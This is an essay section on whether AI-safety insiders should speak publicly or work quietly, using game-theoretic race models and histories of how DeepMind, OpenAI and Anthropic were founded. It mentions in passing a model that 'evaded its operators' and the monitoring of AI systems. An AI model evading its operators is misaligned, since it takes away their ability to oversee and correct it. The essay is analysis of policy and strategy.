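Trust helps with companies. OpenAI is unlikely to have shown its internal code to two testers it considered hostile. Trust may matter less with legislatures than people assume, at least for getting a first meeting. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, Orpheus describes holding 50 to 70 meetings with US congressional staff in May and June 2023.

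The meetings had a modest effect. Orpheus thought they had mostly made staffers think more about AI risk and give it higher priority. Many staffers asked for draft legislation. Congressional staff handle many subjects, and they would rather receive a short bill they can rewrite or discard than a new problem without a solution. An adviser who has access but no proposal may therefore be received warmly but achieve little.

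Insiders can also lose their access. In October 2026 three former OpenAI employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, alleged that the company had fired them on pretexts, to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. If the allegation is true, insiders can lose their jobs even for working with outside researchers, a much milder step than a press campaign.

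Anthropic's August risk report supports the case for private communication, because the private version was franker than the public one about how much AI had sped up the company's research. But people often soften their views in private as well. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares of MIRI recalls a dinner with an elected official at which he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that they were more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, possibly starting within three years. One anecdote from a campaigner is weak evidence, but it shows how a private meeting can fail when each guest guesses that the listener isn't ready to hear their real concerns.

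The claim that publicity can backfire has better support. The commentator Anton Leicht, whom Transformer interviewed, thinks the field's main strengths are its expert credibility and a vague public preference for regulating AI, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. The Center for AI Safety parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after just over two weeks, when clips surfaced of him saying that the right reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language.

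Yet Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks published their September warnings while working at Anthropic. Its chief executive was calling for a slowdown at the time, so people elsewhere may have less freedom. Still, a sober personal statement seems much less risky than Leicht's general warning suggests, at least at some companies.

### Whether silence misleads

Discretion also affects people outside the private discussions. If those who know most about AI speak mildly about its risks, everyone else may reasonably conclude that the danger is small.

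*Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Alfour, 2023) argues that a halt to progress towards human-level AI seems politically impossible partly because so many people who want one won't say so. Leahy and Alfour had met many people who privately thought that progress should stop, but considered a halt unachievable and so promoted something more modest. These people avoided outright falsehoods, but their listeners took the modest proposal for what they really wanted. When Leahy and Alfour called for a halt themselves, others told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed.

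Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a developer's promise to add safeguards as its models become more capable. They accused supporters of endorsing these policies loudly while saying much less about their own belief that a saner world would stop. Amodei could then use such a policy to present a moratorium as extreme.

Leahy and Alfour called this lying, meaning hiding beliefs in ways that predictably mislead others. Alfour's follow-up, *On lies and liars*, stretches the word to cover omissions and even accidents. A critic replied that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15, provided they don't deny wanting $20. That is a fair answer to the moral charge, but it doesn't help a legislator who never thinks to ask about the $20 and votes assuming $15 would solve the problem.

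Alfour also doubted that arguing with AI developers in private does much good. Friends would tell him that an opponent had conceded a new point in conversation, and he would then see the opponent ignore it in public, in one case the next day. He concluded that private debate gives the other side practice. Some people do change their minds in private, but an insider can't easily tell a real concession from a polite one.

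A California bill, SB 1047, became a test case for mild language. According to Soares, it more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters, some of them friends, to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature passed a weakened version, and the governor vetoed it. One drafter concluded that the bill was slightly too controversial. Soares thought it was too timid, because national politicians attacked it as ordinary regulation that would favour large firms or help China. He argued that a request for annual reports looked "fishy" if the drafters really expected everyone to die.

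He admitted that the veto fitted both explanations. A commenter on his essay asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger, given that AI companies and investors had lobbied against it. Soares recalled saying at the time that his version would be less likely to pass but would improve the public conversation, though he wasn't sure his memory was reliable. So the two camps had partly different goals. The drafters wanted a law in 2024, and Soares wanted politicians to understand what the law was for. Lau and colleagues report that California passed two modest laws on independent AI evaluators and auditors in September 2026, but these followed such an alarming summer that either camp could claim them as evidence.

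Staying quiet can also damage researchers' credibility. If they speak mildly for years and then announce that they expected a catastrophe all along, people will ask why they hid it and may suspect that they are still hiding something. Speaking frankly can damage credibility too. One researcher who signed a public letter in 2023 calling for a pause later thought it had been premature, and feared that early alarms would use up political support that a later pause would need. A person can reduce both risks by stating their honest estimate early and leaving open which policy should follow. That would avoid the false picture Leahy and Alfour describe without committing the speaker to a policy they doubt.

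### Replies from people inside the companies

In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Buteau and Bagiński (2025) argued that employees of AI developers who had joined to make AI safer, and who would prefer a ban to the current race, should say so publicly. These employees could keep their jobs and say they were willing to stop if enough others did. Several employees replied, and they disagreed with one another.

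One Anthropic employee who worked on capabilities called the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless and thought a moratorium lasting decades would be an improvement. They stayed because they wanted Anthropic to have more influence than its rivals, and reported saying such things inside the company without many social consequences. An OpenAI employee disagreed. They thought AI was very unlikely to kill or disempower humanity within a few decades and that a pause would deprive people of its benefits, though they would support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance. Outsiders who assume that every quiet employee is secretly pessimistic will therefore be wrong about some of them.

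The fullest defence of staying quiet came from Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, in the discussion below the post. He thought a ban was politically unlikely and preferred to push for policies that might happen. He expected that if he called for a ban publicly, it would either go unnoticed or annoy people inside the company. Senior managers might then see safety researchers in general as troublemakers and stop listening to them. He suggested writing an internal memo or sharing frightening test results in popular company channels, which would reach colleagues without embarrassing the employer.

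Nanda conceded that companies often edit podcast interviews with their staff and may withdraw permission from people who cause trouble. He said the public should assume that anyone representing a large company is not speaking their full mind, but acknowledged that viewers of his own interviews might draw false conclusions. He considered this a real drawback but worth accepting.

Soares disagreed on this point. Companies point to their alignment researchers when they justify continuing, so he thought a researcher who gives hopeful interviews and can't mention the danger makes the race look more respectable than it is. If the job required that silence, he would prefer the researcher to leave and explain why, as Jacob Coxon later did at Anthropic. He said elected officials had told him they noticed that AI companies never ask governments to stop everyone, including the companies themselves.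 He would accept a friendly aside in each interview that stopping would be better.

Nanda doubted that more than 50 employees of the AI companies would say this publicly. Far more employees signed the July 2026 letter, but its request was much milder, so his forecast may still be right. The letter suggests employees will speak up together when the request is moderate.

One commenter, who put the risk of disaster at around 25 percent, couldn't honestly say "this should stop" because a badly designed halt could make things worse. They gave the example of Iranian leftists, who wanted the Shah gone and got a regime they hadn't wanted. A researcher who had once agreed with Nanda changed their mind after working at OpenAI, where they had felt a vague fear of talking publicly but could seldom name anything concrete to be afraid of. They now thought that quiet influence achieves little in the long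 run and may strengthen the taboo against speaking out.

Government insiders face a similar problem. In the dialogue *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a former employee of Leahy's company who had moved to Washington said she had become more sympathetic to people working with government. She disliked the talk of lying and cowardice, but she agreed that AI policy people systematically mislead others about how worried they are, by leaving out their main concern and discussing AI in a tone that doesn't match their fear.

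Nanda's position is strongest for a researcher who has specific decisions to influence and makes few public appearances. It is much weaker for a well-known researcher whose interviews reassure a large audience, and even weaker for someone who can't name anything their influence has changed.

### Three researchers for every advocate

Some critics think too many people do quiet work. In 2025 an American advocate for AI regulation estimated that the country's AI governance field had three to four researchers for every advocate, and argued that the ratio should be reversed.

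The advocate went through organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles and sorted people by job title. The advocate counted policy analysts as researchers and government relations associates as advocates, and divided managers and support staff between the two groups. This gave the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 to one. The count excluded technical alignment researchers, government employees, most professors, the 22 staff of the research group Epoch AI and the ten at the advocate's own organisation. Adding Epoch's staff as researchers and the other ten as advocates would bring the ratio to about 3.4. The advocate calculated that the ratio would stay close to three even if researchers spent a tenth of their time on advocacy.

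The argument from these numbers is that governance research helps mostly by making advocates more effective, so adding researchers achieves little when there are too few advocates to use their work.

The estimate of where people worked in 2025 is rough. The advocate made quick judgements about who belonged in the field and kept the list of names private. Most of the field's institutional donors had also refused to fund the advocate's organisation, so the conclusion deserves careful scrutiny, though anyone could repeat the count from public pages. The count excluded industry lobbyists. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by AI executives and investors, has raised more than $75 million, so advocates for regulation are probably more outnumbered than the ratio implies.

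The ratio can't show that moving a researcher into advocacy would reduce risk. That depends on whether good proposals already exist and only need someone to present them, and Orpheus's meetings offer evidence both ways. One person could fill two months with appointments, which suggests a shortage of advocates, but the staff wanted draft bills, which somebody has to research and write. The ratio also doesn't measure the balance between disclosure and quiet work, since an advocate who meets officials in private is working quietly.

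### Quiet work when time is short

The value of quiet research depends on whether it finishes before dangerous AI arrives. Suppose dangerous AI has the same chance of arriving each year, given that it hasn't arrived yet, and a 50% chance of arriving within M years. A project that takes T years then has a 0.5^(T/M) chance of finishing first.

| Even chance of dangerous AI within | One-year project | Five-year project | Ten-year project |
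|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 71% | 18% | 3% |
| 5 years | 87% | 50% | 25% |
| 15 years | 95% | 79% | 63% |

These figures are upper limits on the chance that a project helps, because the project also has to succeed and developers have to use the result. Someone whose view shifts from the bottom row to the top should nearly give up on ten-year projects but can still justify many that take a year. MIRI lost hope in research partly for this reason.

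AI may also speed up safety research. If it halves both the time a project takes and the time until dangerous systems arrive, the chances in the table stay the same. The chances get worse if AI helps more with capabilities, which is likely if Bostrom is right that developers get clearer feedback on performance than on safety. They improve if developers direct much of their AI labour to alignment. Some researchers want to delay a pause until AI can do more of that work, but this plan depends on noticing the right moment and still having time to act.

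Short timelines also reduce the value of influence that people build slowly. A young researcher who plans to spend ten years becoming a trusted adviser may not have enough time, and AI won't do much to speed up a promotion or a friendship with a minister. Public campaigns lose value too, because laws and treaties often take years. Work that can bring results within months keeps its value, such as a three-week test of a monitoring system, a specific request to an executive or a well-timed public statement. An employee whose concern is rejected can gather better evidence or wait for a new manager before taking it to someone else, but has much less reason to wait if they expect dangerous AI in two years rather than fifteen.

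## How information about capabilities changes a race

Anyone who tells the public what a developer's AI can do also tells that developer's competitors. They might cut safety work to catch up, or they might see they are too far behind and stop trying. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have studied this with mathematical models of a race. The models are much simpler than the AI industry, but they make clear what each prediction depends on.

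### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman), a 2013 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that was published in a journal in 2016, sets out the best-known model. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winning project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

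A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, while at 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is high, a strong team can take full precautions and still win, but when it is low, a team can gain a lot by taking risks.

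In the report's analysis, the Nash equilibrium depends on what the teams know. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, they all choose the same safety level, s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its winning system would now be more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1.

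With private information, each team knows only its own capability. Stronger teams can be more cautious, and a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to 1.

With public information, every team knows every other team's capability. The strongest team always wins, and its safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ. Winning would then be worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. These are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it.

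Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall chance of disaster. (The letter e is always enmity here, not the mathematical constant.)

| What teams know | Chance of disaster when μ is low | Chance of disaster when μ is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − μ/(en), if μ < en | 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)], if μ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)^n / [(n + 1)μ^n] |
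| Everyone's capability | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)], if μ < e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)^(n + 1) / [e(n + 1)μ^n] |

### Two examples

With two teams, the formulas give these results:

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the race between bitter rivals (enmity 1), public information is the most dangerous. Suppose the teams have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8. If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger one knows it is near the top of the range and chooses a safety level of 0.95. If both capabilities are public, it knows its rival is just behind and chooses a safety level of only 0.1. Public information helps when the teams are far apart, but in this example the harm it does in close races outweighs that benefit.

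In the race with less enmity and a low μ, public information is safer than private information. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks, and even the best possible team chooses a safety level of just 0.33. When capabilities are public, a team with a lead of 0.25 can choose 0.5, because the runner-up minds losing less and gives up earlier. For any given lead, halving enmity doubles the safety level a leader can choose, up to the maximum, but it has less effect when teams can't see their rivals' capabilities.

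As μ grows, the risk eventually falls much faster under private information than under public information, because a private race is dangerous only when every team is weak, while a public race is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close. Adding teams always makes a public race more dangerous, but it can make a private one safer when μ is high, since at least one team is then likely to be strong.

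Ignorance is safest in both examples, and Armstrong and colleagues found that this holds in general. In 2013 they thought AI researchers were close to such ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers now track their own progress in detail, as METR's review of Anthropic's internal data showed, so in practice the choice is between private and public information.

### How luck changes the result

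In that model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states to build a dangerous technology. A state whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m measures how decisive a lead is. At m = 0 each state has an even chance of winning, and as m grows the leader's chance approaches certainty, as in the older model.

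Learning a rival's position can make a race safer or more dangerous. States compete less if they find they are far apart, but both cut safety to get ahead if they find they are nearly level. Luck mainly weakens the second effect. When the outcome depends more on luck, a small cut in safety barely changes the odds of winning, so level states have little reason to make it. When rivals don't know each other's capabilities, much of the danger comes from weak states that take risks without knowing how far behind they are, and luck reduces that danger more slowly.

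Public information is therefore less risky than private information unless small leads are nearly decisive. In the paper's main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public information becomes the riskier of the two above about m = 6, where the leader wins about 65 percent of the time with a lead of 0.1 and 95 percent with a lead of 0.5. The older formulas give a risk of about 49 percent for both kinds of information at these values, so any difference in risk here comes from the role of luck in the race.

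Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expected it to be low in new fields and high in the final stages of a race, when everyone knows what a given effort will achieve. They could then cite experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. AI has since matured, and it now has several strong competitors, which probably makes it more dangerous to publish who is ahead. But no one has built superintelligence yet, and a company that is behind could still find a better method.

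They illustrated the effects with Cold War races. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Reliable information about the gap might have prevented some of that build-up. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, instead intensified competition by showing the United States that a close rival was ahead. President Eisenhower then gave new priority to a satellite programme he had neglected.

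These cases show that both effects are plausible, but they were chosen to fit the theory and have other possible explanations. The missile race also involved a boast that nobody could check, a kind of disclosure that the model leaves out. OpenAI's September announcement about its next model was similar, because competitors learned that they might be behind but not by how much, and could easily have assumed the worst.

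### When rivals can respond to each other

Both models let each competitor choose its safety level only once, so nobody can agree to slow down only if the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, g, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed. Whenever the more capable AI is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits.

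The outcome depends on the size of that risk. Let α be the rate at which a company's profits grow with its own capability, and β the rate at which they shrink with its rival's. If the risk per unit of time is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race. If it is above (1 − g)α, they can keep to a safe pace, and a race in which both always go at full speed is no longer stable. Between those limits, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

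In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a risk of 0.9, both companies would be better off if they slowed down together. But if a company with a small lead slows down for a while and its rival never does, the company ends up with about 1.5 percent less than if it had kept racing.

Secrecy makes a joint slowdown harder to sustain. A company that can hide its progress can speed up and build a lasting lead before its rival notices. When the risk is moderate, the companies can keep to a safe pace only if each sees the other's progress soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay. More openness doesn't help when the risk is too low to restrain anyone, and when the risk is high enough, the companies can keep to a safe pace even with long delays.

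Capability information can therefore do harm when companies are racing without an agreement, but once they have one, it is needed to check that they are keeping it. The heads of several American AI companies spoke in favour of slowing down in the autumn of 2026, so the case for letting them see each other's progress is stronger than it was a year earlier. They would need regular information that they could trust, which an employee's leak to a journalist does not provide.

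### An experiment with human players

Real people may not behave like the players in a model. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each person played a company in a technology race and chose safe or unsafe development in every round.

| Choice | Payoff if the rival is safe | Payoff if the rival is unsafe | Progress |
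|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 | 1 step |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 | 1.5 steps |

Each race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who had made the most progress won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, reaching 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, if the winner had chosen it in every round.

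From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90 than at 60 percent and that a person's general attitude to risk would predict their choices, but the results supported neither prediction.

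Those choices left the players as a group worse off. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose safe development would earn 59 units each. If both always chose unsafe development, they could expect about 61 units each with a maximum risk of 10 percent, 27 with 60 percent and 7 with 90 percent. But a player whose rival was always safe could take the whole prize with a single unsafe choice. Even in the riskiest group, that choice would carry only a 10 percent chance of a setback in a nine-round race. This temptation may help explain why raising the maximum risk made so little difference.

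The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. Players had more than twice the odds of choosing unsafe development if their rival had just done so. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless, is weaker. After both players had chosen safe development, the player who was ahead was less likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimates pointed slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers hadn't planned either analysis in advance.

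All players could see each other's choices and progress, so the experiment can't show whether public information is more dangerous than private information. The setback also hurt only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. The finding about rivals' moves is still relevant to disclosures about a company's conduct, because news that one developer skipped a safety check may encourage others to do the same, unless it also leads to enough public pressure to stop them. A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), found that AI models played more extreme strategies than people did, so researchers can't simply use models in place of people to test this.

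### What a warning about risk changes

The race models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu vary what competitors know about capability, but a public warning is mostly about risk. If an engineer says that nobody knows how to control the next generation of AI, rivals learn very little about who is ahead. The finding that public information about capability can make a race more dangerous therefore does not count against such a warning.

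The model of Armstrong and colleagues can also show what happens when teams change their minds about the risk. Suppose they learn that every shortcut is k times as dangerous as they had thought, so that the winner causes a disaster with probability k(1 − s). Cutting corners now gains a team less speed for each extra percentage point of risk, and ability matters more by comparison. This has the same effect on the race as replacing μ with kμ, and the chance of disaster falls as μ rises, unless it is already zero. The table shows the results for two bitter rivals, with an enmity of 1 and μ at 2.

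| How dangerous shortcuts are | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| As dangerous as the teams think | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Twice as dangerous, but no team knows | 0% | 58% | 60% |
| Twice as dangerous, and every team knows | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Whether the teams understand the risk matters far more here than whether they know each other's capabilities. A warning that convinced every team of the true danger but also revealed how capable each of them is would lower the risk from 58 to 23 percent, while one that left out the capabilities would lower it to 8 percent. An engineer can often get close to the better result by describing how a model evaded its operators without saying how many months the model is ahead of its competitors.

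These figures are for a warning that is true and that everyone believes. Exaggerating the warning would even improve the model's results, because the model leaves out the harm from delaying AI's benefits or losing the public's trust.

The effect of a warning also depends on whether people conclude that precautions can reduce the risk. Suppose they come to believe that AI has a fixed chance of causing a disaster however careful its makers are. That lowers the value of winning and the value of letting a rival win by the same proportion, so in this model no team changes its safety level. MIRI's call for a shutdown comes close to this kind of warning, but it gives developers a reason to stop, which isn't an option in the model.

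*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. Pausing means putting safety first and accepting slower progress. Each state values a safe victory at 1, a safe defeat at 0 and a catastrophe at −C. When the two are equally capable and fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, a state whose rival pauses does better by pausing too if C is at least 1.6. If the rival races, pausing is better only if C is at least 8.9. When a safe defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, these thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

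A warning that makes catastrophe seem worse can therefore make a joint pause possible long before either state would pause alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather stop if it is confident that the other will. Two of the people who wrote the Roussel paper work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, and the 15 percent figure is an assumption. Still, anyone can put other numbers into the formulas.

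### When a warning about risk fails to help

A warning may do little good if an important rival doesn't believe it. Suppose two bitter rivals have public capabilities, and the stronger team leads by 0.75. Before the warning, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75 and accepts a 25 percent risk of disaster. If both teams learn that shortcuts are twice as dangerous as they thought, the runner-up has no worthwhile way to overtake, so the leader can take full precautions. If only the leader believes the warning, the runner-up is as willing to cut corners as before. The leader has to stay at 0.75 to win, and now thinks the risk is 50 percent. Taking full precautions would let the runner-up win with a safety level of 0.25, which the leader believes would make disaster certain.

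It also helps less when losing seems as bad as disaster. A team that feels this way and expects to lose has no reason to avoid a gamble that might succeed. In the model with public capabilities, a leader can take full precautions only if its lead is at least e/k. Higher enmity raises that threshold, and belief in greater danger lowers it. If two teams are exactly level, neither takes any precautions, however dangerous they think shortcuts are. That extreme result depends on the absence of luck, but *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of international technology races by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, supports a similar conclusion. It finds that the weaker competitor is willing to cut corners to gamble for an advantage when it is fairly close behind and the competitors are highly adversarial.

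A warning can also convince every developer and still be too weak to change their behaviour. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who copy whatever works best for others. When unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast and the prize for winning soon is large, safe behaviour spreads only if the risk of a setback is above 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe behaviour spreads even though everyone would be better off if all were safe. A warning that raised the perceived risk from 40 to 70 percent would therefore not make developers behave more safely, though it might make them more willing to accept regulation. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies racing towards artificial general intelligence. Above a critical market size, they keep racing even though they expect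 that achieving it will, on average, leave them worse off.

Fear of AI can also make a company go faster if it thinks its rivals are more careless than it is. If it believes a rival's AI would probably cause a disaster, losing seems worse, which has much the same effect as greater enmity. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) discusses a related problem, the "Saviour's Trap", which arises when competitors disagree about the risk. Jacob Coxon's account of colleagues at Anthropic who kept racing fits this pattern. A warning about one reckless company or country could strengthen its rivals' belief that they must build the technology first. Someone who wants to slow the whole race has a better chance if they say that nobody, including their own employer, knows how to build such a system safely.

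## Whether earlier warnings drew people into building AI

Warnings that AI could be powerful enough to end humanity may frighten most people but lead a few to build it. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that people who feared superintelligence inspired the founding of OpenAI and other leading developers by spreading the belief that it was achievable and supremely powerful. Landau-Taylor thinks the people who fear it are now making the same mistake with Western governments.

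If earlier warnings did draw people into building AI, that is the best historical argument for discretion, and an example of an attention hazard with enormous consequences. But the argument has several steps, and each needs its own evidence.

| Step | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Founders or investors met the idea of powerful AI through people who feared it | Dated accounts of where they first met it |
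| The warning made them want to build or fund it | Signs that they had no such ambition before |
| Without them, the company would have started much later or never | A shortage of other founders and other money |
| The company made things worse | A comparison with whoever would have led instead |

A warning can also draw people into building AI. Some may join because they are ambitious and hear that AI will be powerful, and others because they worry that someone careless will build it and think they could do better.

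### DeepMind

In 2009 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a talk in which he predicted superintelligence by about 2030 and described it as a threat that people might be unable to control. When someone in the audience asked how to stop it, Legg repeated the question and giggled. In an interview with Ferriss (2026), *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby says this talk led to DeepMind's founding the following year. In 2011 Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", according to *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, a critical Salon essay by the philosopher Émile P. Torres.

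Legg therefore saw the danger and went ahead, but it is less clear that a warning first interested him in AI. Torres traces Legg's links with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, to a mailing list that Yudkowsky started in 2001. Its stated topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", a point at which AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Yudkowsky was still trying to speed up AI then, so Legg may have encountered enthusiasm for AI before any warning about it.

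Demis Hassabis, who became DeepMind's chief executive, had a different motive. In a talk reported by McDowell (2026), he recalled telling investors in 2010 that the company would first solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Mallaby describes Hassabis's wish to understand nature as almost religious. Neither account suggests that fear drew him in.

The warnings mattered more for funding. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Summit with the engineer Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel as an annual conference on the promise and danger of advanced AI. 1843's *DeepMind and Google* reports that Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation, mainly to reach Thiel. He won Thiel's attention by talking about chess. Business Insider, retelling a New York Times report, puts Thiel's investment at about $2.25 million, while Torres gives $1.85 million. Few investors wanted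 to fund such a project in 2010, so the introduction may have been hard to replace. The warning itself doesn't seem to have persuaded Thiel, who had told the 2009 summit that a robot uprising was not his biggest fear.

It did persuade Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had become rich as a founding engineer of Skype. Fortune (2020) reported that Tallinn first worried about AI after investing in DeepMind. But Tallinn told the physicist and podcaster Steve Hsu in April 2026 that his worry began earlier, with Yudkowsky's essays in 2007 or 2008 and a meeting in 2009. In August 2011, he told a physics conference in Copenhagen that AI superior to humans would wipe them out. Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011) recorded the warning a day later. Torres dates Tallinn's investment in DeepMind to the same year.

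Tallinn's fund joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company. He said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* that he wants "to displace money that doesn't care". A warning had led him to invest in the technology he feared, but others had already founded the company and provided its first funding.

### OpenAI

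OpenAI fits the argument better. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he emailed Elon Musk that he thought almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If so, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes the message, which became public when Musk sued OpenAI. A reader commenting on *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman* wrote that both men had read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the danger, and had met Bostrom in 2015.

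The two men had also discussed a public letter calling for regulation. In a June exchange published in Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, Altman suggested waiting to release the letter until the new laboratory was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

They worried about who would control AI as well as whether anyone could. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and two OpenAI colleagues recalled his fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at almost any mental task). That fear gave them a reason to start a competitor, which the fear of uncontrollable AI does not do on its own. The two labs were competing from the day OpenAI launched, when Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to everyone on the team, and proposed raising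 each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000.

In 2023 Altman posted that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Because it comes from a founder, this is the most direct evidence that warnings drew people into building AI. But the post was also a joke at a critic's expense, since it added that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize, and Torres accepts that Altman was partly trolling.

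In 2017, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, directed $30 million to OpenAI. One participant in the forum discussion *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs* defended this as probably the funder's best grant. The grant can't explain why OpenAI began, because it came after OpenAI was founded.

### Anthropic

The founders of Anthropic didn't need a warning to learn that AI was powerful, because they had been building it at OpenAI. Their leader, Dario Amodei, had said in an interview that he saw no reason in principle why AGI couldn't destroy humanity. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the group left partly because they thought OpenAI gave safety too little attention.

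Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard the news, and led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million. He welcomed a company focused on safety, but he also thought that "this is proliferation". He turned down a board seat because he thought it would be a conflict of interest, and argued for appointing someone who shared his concerns.

Concern about AI risk shaped both the founding and the funding of Anthropic. It convinced capable people that they should build AI more carefully than their former employer did. This differs from alerting strangers to a promising technology.

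A cautious company can speed up a race without meaning to. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but waited because of safety concerns. A reader's *Book review* of Mallaby's biography of Hassabis says that OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT in 2022 after hearing a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Mallaby concludes that companies had little reason to go slowly once the public had embraced ChatGPT. Five months later, Hassabis told him, "This is wartime". OpenAI might well have released a chatbot soon afterwards anyway, but Anthropic's existence seems to have hurried it.

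### Whether the race would have happened anyway

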